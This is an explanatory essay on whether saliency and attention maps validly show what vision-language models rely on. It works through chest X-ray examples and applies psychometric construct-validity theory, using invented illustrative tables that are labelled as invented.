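# Construct validity of saliency and attention maps as explanations of model grounding

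## What the maps compute and what they are taken to show

A saliency map gives each part of a model's input (a pixel, a patch of pixels or a word) a score for how much that part mattered to the model's output. Software usually draws the scores over the input, with warmer colours for higher scores. An attention map is a saliency map whose scores come from the attention weights of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. Researchers use both to explain vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text or a score for how well the two match.

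Suppose a user gives a VLM a chest X-ray and asks, "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in the image?" The model outputs "yes", and the software displays the X-ray with a red glow over the heart. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) put questions of this form to six VLMs in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. A reader who sees the glow will naturally conclude that the model based its answer on the heart region. Whether the map warrants that conclusion is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure's scores support the interpretation people place on them.

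The conclusion matters most in medicine. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports that heatmaps increasingly accompany VLM answers on chest X-rays. *MEDIC-AD* (2026), a paper presenting a medical VLM, says these heatmaps show how words correspond to places in the image, and recommends them for auditing models and analysing errors. Engineers use saliency maps on classifiers that inspect factory products. *ColPali* (2024) describes a document search system that ranks page images against a typed query, and offers a heatmap for each query term as a view of the "model focus zones". *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) uses attention maps to study how VLMs read charts.

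### From image to answer

Most current VLMs consist of a visual encoder, a connector and a language model (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025, *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*). The encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches, typically 14, 16 or 32 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector. With 14-pixel patches, an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches.

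LLaVA, the VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, has a particularly simple connector. Its encoder $g$ comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. A learned matrix $W$ then converts the encoder's output for the image $X_v$ into visual tokens $H_v$:

$$H_v = W \cdot g(X_v)$$

Each visual token has the same length as the vectors by which the language model represents words, so the visual tokens can stand in one sequence with the tokens of the question. The language model produces the answer $X_a$ one token at a time. The probability of an answer of $L$ tokens, given the image and the question $X_q$, is

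$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens already produced and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues write the image into every factor to emphasise that it grounds every answer. The notation guarantees less than that. It makes the image available at each step, but the probability of "yes" could be the same for every X-ray, if the wording of the question were enough to settle it.

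### Attention and its weights

Inside the language model, tokens exchange information through attention. For every token, a layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, stack these vectors into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ and define

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

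The product $QK^T$ compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on. Dividing these scores by the square root of $d_k$, the number of dimensions in each key, keeps them from growing with that number. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, giving positive weights that add to one. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's new content is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

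An attention map displays these weights. They are shares of a fixed total, so a head cannot give every token a low weight, even when no token contains useful information.

A layer runs the calculation several times in parallel, each time with different learned matrices, and each such run is a head. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. A VLM with 32 layers of 32 heads would hold 1,024 separate sets of weights for the word "yes" alone. The simplest way to get one picture is to average them. If $A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to patch $j$ when it processes token $t$, then the score of the patch is

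$$m_j = \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,j}$$

for $N$ layers and $H$ heads. The software arranges the 256 scores in their 16 by 16 grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray, rescales the numbers and colours them. Hutchinson and colleagues follow this outline: they aggregate attention over all heads and layers and map it back onto the patch grid, which gives one map for each token of the answer.

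Attention maps are appealing partly because the model already computes the weights. Xiong and colleagues measured 0.42 seconds per question for an attention map from a single head, compared with 2.64 seconds for a map made by hiding regions and 7.60 seconds for integrated gradients. When they introduced the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues named more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of attention.

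### Other ways to compute a map

Attention rollout starts from a weakness of the plain average. By the upper layers, the vector at a patch's position already mixes information from many other positions, so attention to that position is no longer attention to that patch. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, therefore trace the weights back to the input. They average the heads of each layer into $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$, add the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection (the path by which a layer's input passes unchanged into its output), and multiply through the layers:

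$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(N)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Each entry of $R$ sums over all the paths from an input token to a final position, assuming that each weight is the proportion of information passed along, which Abnar and Zuidema call a simplification. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise limits the words "influence" and "information flow" to the propagation that $R$ encodes, which need not match what happens to the model's internal vectors. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on an encoder, where every token can attend to every other. The language model in a VLM is usually a decoder, where tokens cannot attend to later ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will then favour the start of the sequence unless the user corrects for it. Rollout also does not depend on which answer is being explained,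 as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. It gives the same map for "yes" and "no" when computed at the position where the model chooses between them.

Gradient methods are specific to an answer. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for "yes" on image $x$. The input gradient of pixel $i$,

$$m_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

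measures how fast the score changes when that pixel changes very slightly. Integrated gradients accumulate this quantity along a straight line from a reference image $x'$, often an all-black one, to the real image:

$$m_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The choice of reference matters because the formula gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals its reference value, however much the model relies on that pixel. Air-filled lungs are dark in an X-ray, so a black reference keeps scores low in the tissue where many findings appear.

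Grad-CAM works on internal features instead of pixels. With $F^k_j$ as the activation of feature $k$ at patch $j$ in a chosen layer with $P$ patches,

$$m_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k_j\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial F^k_j}$$

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so the map keeps the places where features that favour the answer are active.

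Gradient-weighted attention joins the two approaches. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, developed a method of this type for transformers that combine images and text, with visual question answering as one of its uses. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) gives a version that sums over a chosen range of layers, from $a$ to $b$:

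$$m = \sum_{\ell=a}^{b}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t} \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}_{t}}\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. An attention weight counts only if raising it slightly would raise the score of the answer.

Models of the CLIP kind match images with text and generate no answer. For them, a map can show how similar each patch vector $p_j$ is to the vector $q$ of a word or phrase:

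$$m_j = \frac{q \cdot p_j}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p_j\rVert}$$

ColPali keeps a separate vector for each query term and scores a page by adding up each term's highest match score among the patches. Its heatmap shows the match scores used to rank pages, so it is more directly related to the system's output than an attention map is. However, it only shows how well each patch vector matches a term, and each vector may already contain information from elsewhere on the page.

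An occlusion map comes from hiding a region $R$ and recording the drop in the score:

$$m_R = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the image without that region. Xiong and colleagues hide squares of 8 by 8 pixels by painting them black. They also run RISE, a variant that hides a random half of the squares at once and estimates each square's importance from 64 such masks. Both methods change the input and observe the result. Gradient methods do not, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading their scores as causal effects without assumptions that authors rarely state. Occlusion has an assumption of its own, since an X-ray with a black square in it is unlike the images on which the model learned. Sarpong and Commey's survey concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

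### Choices on the way to a picture

None of these formulas fully determines the map, because whoever makes it must still choose which layers and heads to include and how to combine them. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* tried multiplying across layers, as rollout does, but settled on adding because the sums "captured more interesting artifacts". Xiong and colleagues chose the layer or head for each method by its overlap with experts' boxes on 144 held-out questions. This gives each method a favorable setting for comparison. In a product, the same procedure could mislead, because it selects maps for their resemblance to what a radiologist would mark, and users could mistake that resemblance for a finding about the model.

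The author must also choose which output token to map. For a one-word answer such as "yes", the natural choice is the position that produces that word. A model that reasons step by step may generate a hundred tokens before its answer, each with its own map, and the map for "cardiac" may look very different from the map for "yes". Xiong and colleagues avoid the choice in that setting by explaining the probability of the whole generated text.

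Rescaling removes the absolute size of the scores, which a reader would want to know. Min-max normalisation, a common step, sets the lowest score in a map to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose the 256 patches of the X-ray together receive 50% of all attention in one answer and 0.5% in another, with the same pattern over the patches. After normalisation the two maps are identical, and both show a bright red heart.

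Enlarging the grid adds detail that the scores do not contain. Each score covers a square of 14 by 14 pixels. Smooth interpolation turns these squares into soft shapes whose edges may seem to follow the outline of the heart more closely than a 16 by 16 grid could record. The choice of colours also matters. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* keeps the usual rainbow scale, from dark blue to red, but acknowledges that it is controversial.

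A threshold determines how much of the map counts as highlighted. Xiong and colleagues first kept the top tenth of the non-zero scores in every map, drew boxes around the connected areas and compared them with the experts' boxes. They measured the match by intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Occlusion scored 20.4 per cent, the single attention head 14.0 and integrated gradients 13.2. They then tuned the threshold for each method and model on the held-out questions, leaving the underlying scores unchanged. The figures became 25.8, 25.3 and 26.4, which moved integrated gradients from last to first. The attention head's boxes now covered 70 per cent of the experts' area, up from 23.

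### What people take a map to show

People use a map that highlights the heart to support several claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the model looked at the heart. For an attention map, this is nearly true by definition if "looked" means only that the heart's patches received high weights in the chosen layers and heads. *ColPali* and Hutchinson and colleagues make this kind of claim when they describe focus.

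A stronger claim is that the answer relied on the heart, meaning that changing that part of the image would change the output. If someone covers the heart and the model still answers "yes" with the same confidence, the answer did not rely on it, whatever the weights were. Hutchinson and colleagues recognise that the weights alone do not establish reliance, and add a test that deletes image regions.

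A still stronger claim is that the model used the right evidence. An answer is grounded, in this sense, when it relies on the parts of the image that are evidence for it. If a model answered from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, its answer would rely on the image but would not be grounded. The claim is harder to check than it looks for cardiomegaly, because radiologists commonly judge it by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart compared with the width of the chest, so the evidence includes the edges of the ribcage. Xiong and colleagues note that annotated boxes may fail to capture such global cues, and a map that highlighted only the heart would leave out the width of the chest.

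Much of the literature uses "grounding" to mean something else. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit define visual grounding as the ability to locate objects, regions or concepts that a text describes. Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *XBench*, a benchmark for chest X-ray models, define it as the extent to which textual concepts align with visual evidence. A model could have the ability to locate objects and still give an ungrounded answer. For example, it might draw an accurate box around the heart when asked to find it, but answer a question about cardiomegaly from the question's wording rather than the image.

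In practice, the most important claim based on these maps is that the user can trust the answer. Xiong and colleagues call reliable attribution essential for clinicians' trust, error detection and patient safety. But a grounded answer can still be wrong, for example if the model relies on the heart and the ribcage but misjudges the ratio of their widths.

Faithfulness and plausibility are properties of the map, whereas grounding and reliance are properties of an answer. Building on earlier work, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that the field now uses, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, which for a saliency map means how well its scores reflect the model's reliance on each part of the input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation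 is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct. A faithful map can also look wrong. If the model answered from the label in the corner, a faithful map highlights the corner, and a map that highlights the heart is plausible but unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the model may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They also imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this map than without it, although it shows nothing of how the model reached its output.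 Helping users therefore does not prove that a map is faithful. Expert approval does not prove it either, because experts can judge only whether a map matches their own reasoning.

Sadanandan and Behzadan define faithfulness for a vision-language model by two conditions. The model must use the image at all, and its attention must fall on the regions whose occlusion changes the answer. A map can highlight the heart in red even when either condition fails.

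Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies what it explains. They call instead for measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. This is difficult because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. For that reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

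## Construct validity and what it would require of a map

Psychologists had a similar problem measuring personality. Nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly, so there is no agreed standard to check an anxiety questionnaire against. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Construct validity was the main new idea in its report, and two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, then explained the reasoning behind it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

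A familiar way to validate a test was to choose a criterion and correlate the test with it. An employer who selects workers with a block puzzle need not care what the puzzle measures, as long as the score predicts good work. But this method fails when no criterion fully captures the quality of interest. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A test of rigidity could disagree with that rating and still be the better measure.

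Saliency maps also lack an unquestionable criterion of grounding to be checked against. A radiologist's box shows where a radiologist sees evidence, which may not be what the model used. An occlusion map depends on how the model responds to unfamiliar black squares. Both can still provide evidence about grounding.

### Laws that define a construct

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct by the laws in which it occurs and call the interlocking system of these laws a nomological network. The laws may be statistical, and each may connect two observable quantities, a construct and an observable quantity, or two constructs. Some of the laws must involve observable quantities, or no evidence could count against the theory. Scores on a test support the interpretation "this measures anxiety" when they behave as the laws about anxiety predict.

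Cronbach and Meehl's example is an imaginary test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Anyone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence. An investigator who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival interpretations, such as academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that the test correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and that patients with anxiety states score higher than three other groups. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible. These near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make academic ambition an unlikely explanation.

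Whether a high correlation between two maps supports their validity depends on the theory. A valid map should stay much the same when someone rewords a question about cardiomegaly without changing its meaning, but it should change when the new question is about a broken collarbone.

Cronbach and Meehl describe a case that closely resembles a problem with maps. Researchers had measured "empathy" by asking judges to predict how a person they had briefly observed would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on attributes of the judge that affected how the judge perceived anyone, so a good score was not evidence that the judge had understood this particular person. Similarly, a method that puts high scores in the middle of every X-ray will highlight the heart in most of them, regardless of which parts of the image the model used.

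### Agreement between methods, difference between traits

Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explains that the matrix was partly an attempt to supply the procedure that the nomological network lacked. Campbell and Fiske introduced it in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), which asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the resulting correlations. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different traits.

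Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because scores depend on both what the test measures and how it collects answers. They cite ratings of teachers in which intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. Much of that correlation probably comes from the raters' general liking for some teachers, which psychologists call a halo effect.

In a more striking example from their data, schoolchildren in a 1934 study rated one another and took a word-association test. In the peer ratings, courtesy correlated with honesty at 0.74. Peer-rated courtesy correlated with courtesy on the word-association test at only 0.13. The word-association score was unreliable, which lowers any correlation with it, but the usual correction raises 0.13 only to about 0.27. The peer ratings had far more to do with the method than with courtesy. A researcher who saw only the 0.74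 might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

### Interpretations, uses and causes

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores. The same heatmap can therefore be valid as a display of attention weights but invalid as evidence that a clinician should trust the model's answer. Messick names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure is too narrow, as when a map shows the heart but omits the ribcage edges that the model also relied on. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct affects the scores, as when patches score highly because of their position.

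Messick argued that experiments that change the conditions are probably more illuminating than correlations, and that directly studying the processes behind the responses may be the most illuminating of all. Researchers can do both more easily with a model than with a person. They can run the same VLM on a thousand altered copies of one X-ray, without the earlier copies affecting the later results, and record its internal vectors each time.

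Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, refined this approach by asking for the whole argument that connects a score to its interpretation and use. For the X-ray, that argument runs from attention weights to reliance, from reliance to grounding, and from grounding to trust, and each step needs its own support. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the joint standards of the American educational and psychological testing associations, which similarly tie validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

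Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the mercury expand. They want researchers to study how the attribute affects the score, and to spend less effort on how the attribute correlates with others. Applied to maps, their definition suggests retraining the model so that its reliance shifts from the heart to a label in the corner, and checking whether the red area shifts as well.

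*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares these accounts as foundations for testing large language models (LLMs) on abilities such as reasoning. Freiesleben finds the causal account too demanding because it requires reasoning to exist as an attribute inside the model. Studies of model internals have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick and Kane's account does not require such an attribute, but it gives little help in working out what reasoning is. It also becomes very broad when it includes the ethical consequences of using a score.

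Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network because it gives "reasoning" a definite meaning without assuming that a single thing inside the model corresponds to the word. The network is also more practical for models than for people, since psychologists struggle to test the same participants on many constructs, while it is easy to run more benchmarks on the same model. Freiesleben does not treat the accounts as mutually exclusive, and concedes to Borsboom that correlations do not establish a cause. But if a causal structure exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so their absence counts against the theory.

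The argument against the causal account is weaker for maps than for benchmarks, because reliance is a relation between input and output that researchers can test by changing the input. Once they have specified the change, they don't need a theory about whether reliance "exists" in the model. The nomological network is still useful, because there are many ways to change an image and because grounding adds a claim about which parts of the image are evidence.

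### A network for grounding

One way to define the reliance of an answer on a region $R$ is as the average size of the change in the model's score $f$ when a researcher replaces the content of that region:

$$r_R = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\bigl|\,f(x) - f(x_{R \leftarrow z})\,\bigr|$$

Here $x_{R \leftarrow z}$ is the image with new content $z$ in region $R$, and the average is over all the replacements the researcher allows. If $R^{*}$ is the region that contains the evidence, the answer is grounded to the extent that $r_{R^{*}}$ is large. A fragile model might change its answer after any alteration, so it also matters how $r_{R^{*}}$ compares with the values for other regions of the same size.

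The choice of replacements is part of the definition of $r_R$, since black squares, blurred tissue and the corresponding region from a healthy patient's X-ray can give different values. The healthy region matches the clinical claim most closely, because the claim is about what the model would have answered if the original patient's heart had been normal.

The table sets out relations that should hold if a map measures grounding, using the X-ray as the example.

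| Relation | Prediction | Result that would count against the map |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other measures of reliance | Maps from different methods rank the regions similarly for the same answer | Maps for the same answer agree no better than maps for different answers |
| Recovery of planted evidence | When experimenters train a model to answer from a marker they added, the map highlights the marker | The map still highlights the heart |
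| Response to weights, image and question | The map changes when researchers scramble the model's weights, swap the X-ray or ask about another finding | The map keeps its pattern |
| Effect of alteration | Altering the highlighted regions changes the answer more than altering other regions of equal size | Randomly chosen regions have the same effect |
| Difference from other properties | The map differs from a map of edges and from a map of distance to the centre, and its summary scores do not merely follow the model's confidence | An edge detector, which uses no model, produces much the same picture |
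| Prediction of behaviour | Where the map highlights a hospital label, removing the label tends to change the answer | The location of the highlights does not help to predict which answers will change |

The table omits agreement with a radiologist's box because the network does not predict it in every case. If a model answered from the hospital label, for example, a valid map should miss the box. Once there is reason to think the map reflects reliance, the boxes can be used to judge whether the model relied on the right evidence.

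The relations also differ in how much they can prove. A map should change with the question, but it could do so merely because the wording affects the attention weights, which would show nothing about the answer. Planted evidence, such as a bright marker in the corner of the image, is a harder test because the experimenter knows that the model relies on the marker if altering it reverses the answer. But such a marker is much simpler than the ratio of the heart's width to the chest's. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to success on several dissimilar predictions than on many similar ones, since a rival explanation is unlikely to account for all the dissimilar predictions.

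Even a map that satisfied every relation would omit some information about how the model uses the image. Suppose the model can judge heart size from either the left or the right edge of the heart. Hiding one edge then has no effect, but hiding both changes the answer. A map with one score per patch can highlight both edges or neither, but it cannot show that either edge alone is sufficient. An occlusion map made by hiding one small square at a time would highlight neither edge, which is a clear case of construct underrepresentation.

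Predictions like those in the table can still be too vague to fail. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that this happens often in research on neural networks, and use saliency maps as one of their two case studies. A vivid picture produces a feeling of understanding even if it is unfaithful. Researchers who inspect a few pictures can also unintentionally choose the ones that suit their expectations. Edges make the problem worse because gradient methods tend to emphasise them and people notice them easily. Leavitt and Morcos advise more scepticism the more intuitive a result feels.

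They illustrate their remedy by improving a hypothesis about neurons in several steps, and the same steps work for maps. "Attention maps reveal the model's focus" is hardly testable, because "focus" could mean the attention weights themselves. "Some attention maps highlight the heart" is testable, but it would also be true of a method that highlights the middle of every image. "Covering the highlighted region lowers the probability of 'yes'" is a causal claim, but covering any large region might have the same effect. A strong version predicts that the drop will grow with the map's score and will exceed the drop from covering an equally large region chosen by an edge detector. If the edge detector does equally well, the hypothesis fails. The strong version also predicts that covering the heart will affect the answer about cardiomegaly more than the answer about a broken collarbone.

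### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how Campbell and Fiske's matrix works for maps. A researcher asks a VLM two questions about one chest X-ray, "Is the heart enlarged?" and "Is the left collarbone broken?". The two traits are the model's reliance for each question, and the two methods are attention and occlusion. The researcher makes four maps of 256 patches, one for each question and method, and correlates their scores patch by patch. The values in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two maps made by the same method for slightly different wordings of the same question.

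| | Attention, heart | Attention, collarbone | Occlusion, heart | Occlusion, collarbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, heart | (0.95) | | | |
| Attention, collarbone | 0.80 | (0.95) | | |
| Occlusion, heart | 0.15 | 0.14 | (0.70) | |
| Occlusion, collarbone | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | (0.70) |

Campbell and Fiske first check whether different methods agree on the same trait. Here the correlation between the two methods' maps is 0.15 for both questions, so one map accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation would be statistically significant by conventional standards if the 256 patches were independent, but neighbouring patches usually have similar scores.

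The agreement should also exceed the correlations between maps that differ in both question and method. It does, at 0.15 compared with 0.14 and 0.12, but by so little that the attention map for the heart would barely help anyone pick out the matching occlusion map.

The result is worst where the maps share a method. The attention map for the heart correlates at 0.80 with the attention map for the collarbone and at 0.15 with the occlusion map for the heart. It resembles a map for a different question far more than it resembles another measure of reliance for its own. The scores reflect the method more than the construct. (Campbell and Fiske also check whether the traits relate to each other in the same pattern under every method, which would take at least three questions.)

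Little of the attention map could be specific to the question. Suppose each map is the sum of a pattern common to both questions and an independent remainder, in the same proportions for both maps. The common pattern then accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. A reliability of 0.95 means that about 5 per cent is noise, which leaves about 15 per cent for everything specific to the heart or the collarbone. A viewer could not distinguish these components from a single map.

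The researcher should consider other explanations before concluding that the attention maps are invalid. Noise alone does not explain the 0.15, because dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities raises it only to about 0.18. The model might use the same regions for both questions, which would make the 0.80 legitimate, but the occlusion maps are evidence against this because they correlate at only 0.20 across the questions. However, the black squares used for occlusion might disturb the model in ways unrelated to either finding. The 0.15 would then be uninformative about the attention maps, and the researcher would need another measure of reliance, such as replacing regions with healthy tissue, to interpret the 0.80.

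One image is not enough evidence, so a real study would repeat the comparison over many images and questions. Later statisticians replaced Campbell and Fiske's direct reading of the matrix with formal models of trait and method effects. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these models often fail to converge and that specialists disagree about how to specify them. The simple comparisons are still a good start, particularly when the difference is as large as 0.80 versus 0.15.

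### Objections to borrowing from psychology

Cronbach and Meehl wrote about attributes of people, and their framework may not fit a neural network. This is a serious concern for benchmarks. Freiesleben takes a nomological network for reasoning from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning is associated with working memory, and accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in an LLM. Freiesleben still starts from the human theory because users who hear that a model can reason will understand the word as they would for a person.

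The relations in the network for grounding follow from what it means for an output to depend on an input, so the network doesn't need such a theory. Only the method of testing those relations comes from psychology. Messick extends that method to measures of objects, situations and institutions, as well as people.

The statistics psychologists use to test construct validity are harder to apply to maps. Psychologists correlate scores across separate people, whereas a correlation between two maps runs across neighbouring patches of one image. Two methods that both favour the centre of the image will agree even if neither shows which patches the model relies on. Researchers can reduce this problem by correlating across images instead. For 500 X-rays, they could record the share of each map that falls on the heart and correlate it with how much the model's answer changes when they replace the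 heart in the image.

Psychologists may not routinely run the tests their theory requires. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, reports that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. This is a reason to be wary of copying common practice in psychology, but it does not weaken the logic of the tests.

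Cronbach and Meehl accept some vagueness in a construct, so "grounding" could be a loose term and still have a network. They say that psychologists will know precisely what anxiety is only when they know all the laws about it, but that an incomplete network still gives a construct some meaning. They are stricter about disagreement over what a construct includes. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can validate a test for the second and invalidate it for the first.

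In the literature on VLMs, "grounding" can mean either locating objects or relying on evidence. Authors can resolve this ambiguity by stating which construct they mean, which alterations they allow and what they count as evidence. The evidence is easier to specify for a collarbone fracture, which has a location, than for cardiomegaly, which is judged by the ratio of the heart's width to the chest's. For a question such as "Does this scan look normal?", the evidence may be the whole image, in which case no map could show grounding by singling out a region.

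A tool can be useful without measuring any construct. If radiologists catch more errors with the heatmap than without it, the hospital has reason to use it, just as the employer has reason to use the block puzzle. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that support for what a score means is separate from support for using it, and that validity theory has suffered from giving both the same name. A controlled trial could therefore justify using the heatmap even if the map turned out to be unfaithful, but it would not establish what the map means.

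But the trial would justify only the use it tested. Cronbach and Meehl observe that practitioners usually have to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has measured a correlation, and that they rely on constructs to do so. If the heatmap helped because the tested model's errors happened to coincide with odd-looking maps, the benefit could vanish with the next version of the model. Knowing that the map measures what the model relies on would give some reason to expect the benefit to last. Presenting the red area to users as the reason for the answer is also a claim about what the map means, which a trial of usefulness does not test.

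The hardest problem for the framework is working out why a prediction failed. If an attention map and an occlusion map disagree, the attention map may be wrong, the occlusion map may be wrong, or the theory may be wrong that reliance is a single thing both should measure. Freiesleben recognises this as a case of the Duhem–Quine problem in the philosophy of science. An experiment tests a hypothesis only together with many other assumptions, so a defender of any map can always blame one of those assumptions instead.

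A map becomes harder to defend as the tests become more varied. Someone who blames black squares when the map disagrees with occlusion needs a different excuse if the map also misses a planted marker, and another if it stays the same when the model's weights are scrambled. Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who changes the theory after a failure to test the new version on fresh data. Freiesleben suggests that, in benchmark research, the first suspicion should usually fall on the benchmark, because methods for designing benchmarks are still immature. Saliency maps should likewise usually be the first suspect, at least until one of them has a record of successful predictions.

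With such a record, people can eventually trust a measure over the standard they first checked it against. According to Cronbach and Meehl, people first accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted it over touch because it gave more regular results and fitted a theory of heat. Researchers could likewise come to trust a measure of reliance over the radiologist's box as evidence of what a model used. Until then, Cronbach and Meehl allow developers to keep investigating a measure that has failed, but tell its users to stop relying on it. A hospital could still use a failed map as a hint about where to look, but would need other evidence before using it to accept or reject an answer.

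## What theory says about attention weights and gradients

The formulas for attention and gradients show how a map's scores can differ from a model's reliance on parts of its input, but not how often this happens in practice. Researchers argued about that for several years, using experiments on text models.

### Weights and contributions

A patch affects the output of an attention head through its weight and its value vector, but an attention map displays only the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token $t$ as a sum that includes both:

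$$y_t = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\,u_j$$

Here $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight of patch $j$, and $u_j$ is the patch's value vector after the head's last matrix multiplication. Suppose the score for "yes" rises in proportion to the head's output along some direction $g$. The value effect of patch $j$ is then $e_j = g \cdot u_j$, the amount the patch would add to the score if it had all the attention weight. The patch's actual contribution is $\alpha_{t,j}\,e_j$.

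The table shows this calculation for an invented head that attends to three patches of an X-ray. The contributions add up to a score of 0.70.

| Patch | Weight | Value effect | Contribution | Score if the patch is removed and the other weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Heart | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Rib | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

An attention map would colour the background red, although it adds nothing to the score. The heart contributes 86 per cent of the score but has less than a third of the background's attention weight.

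The last column shows that contribution also differs from reliance. If the background is removed and the other two patches share its weight, the score more than triples because the heart receives part of that weight. If the background is replaced with new content that draws the same weight and also has no value effect, the score does not change. Whether the answer relies on the background therefore depends on how the background is altered, as in the definition of reliance by replacement.

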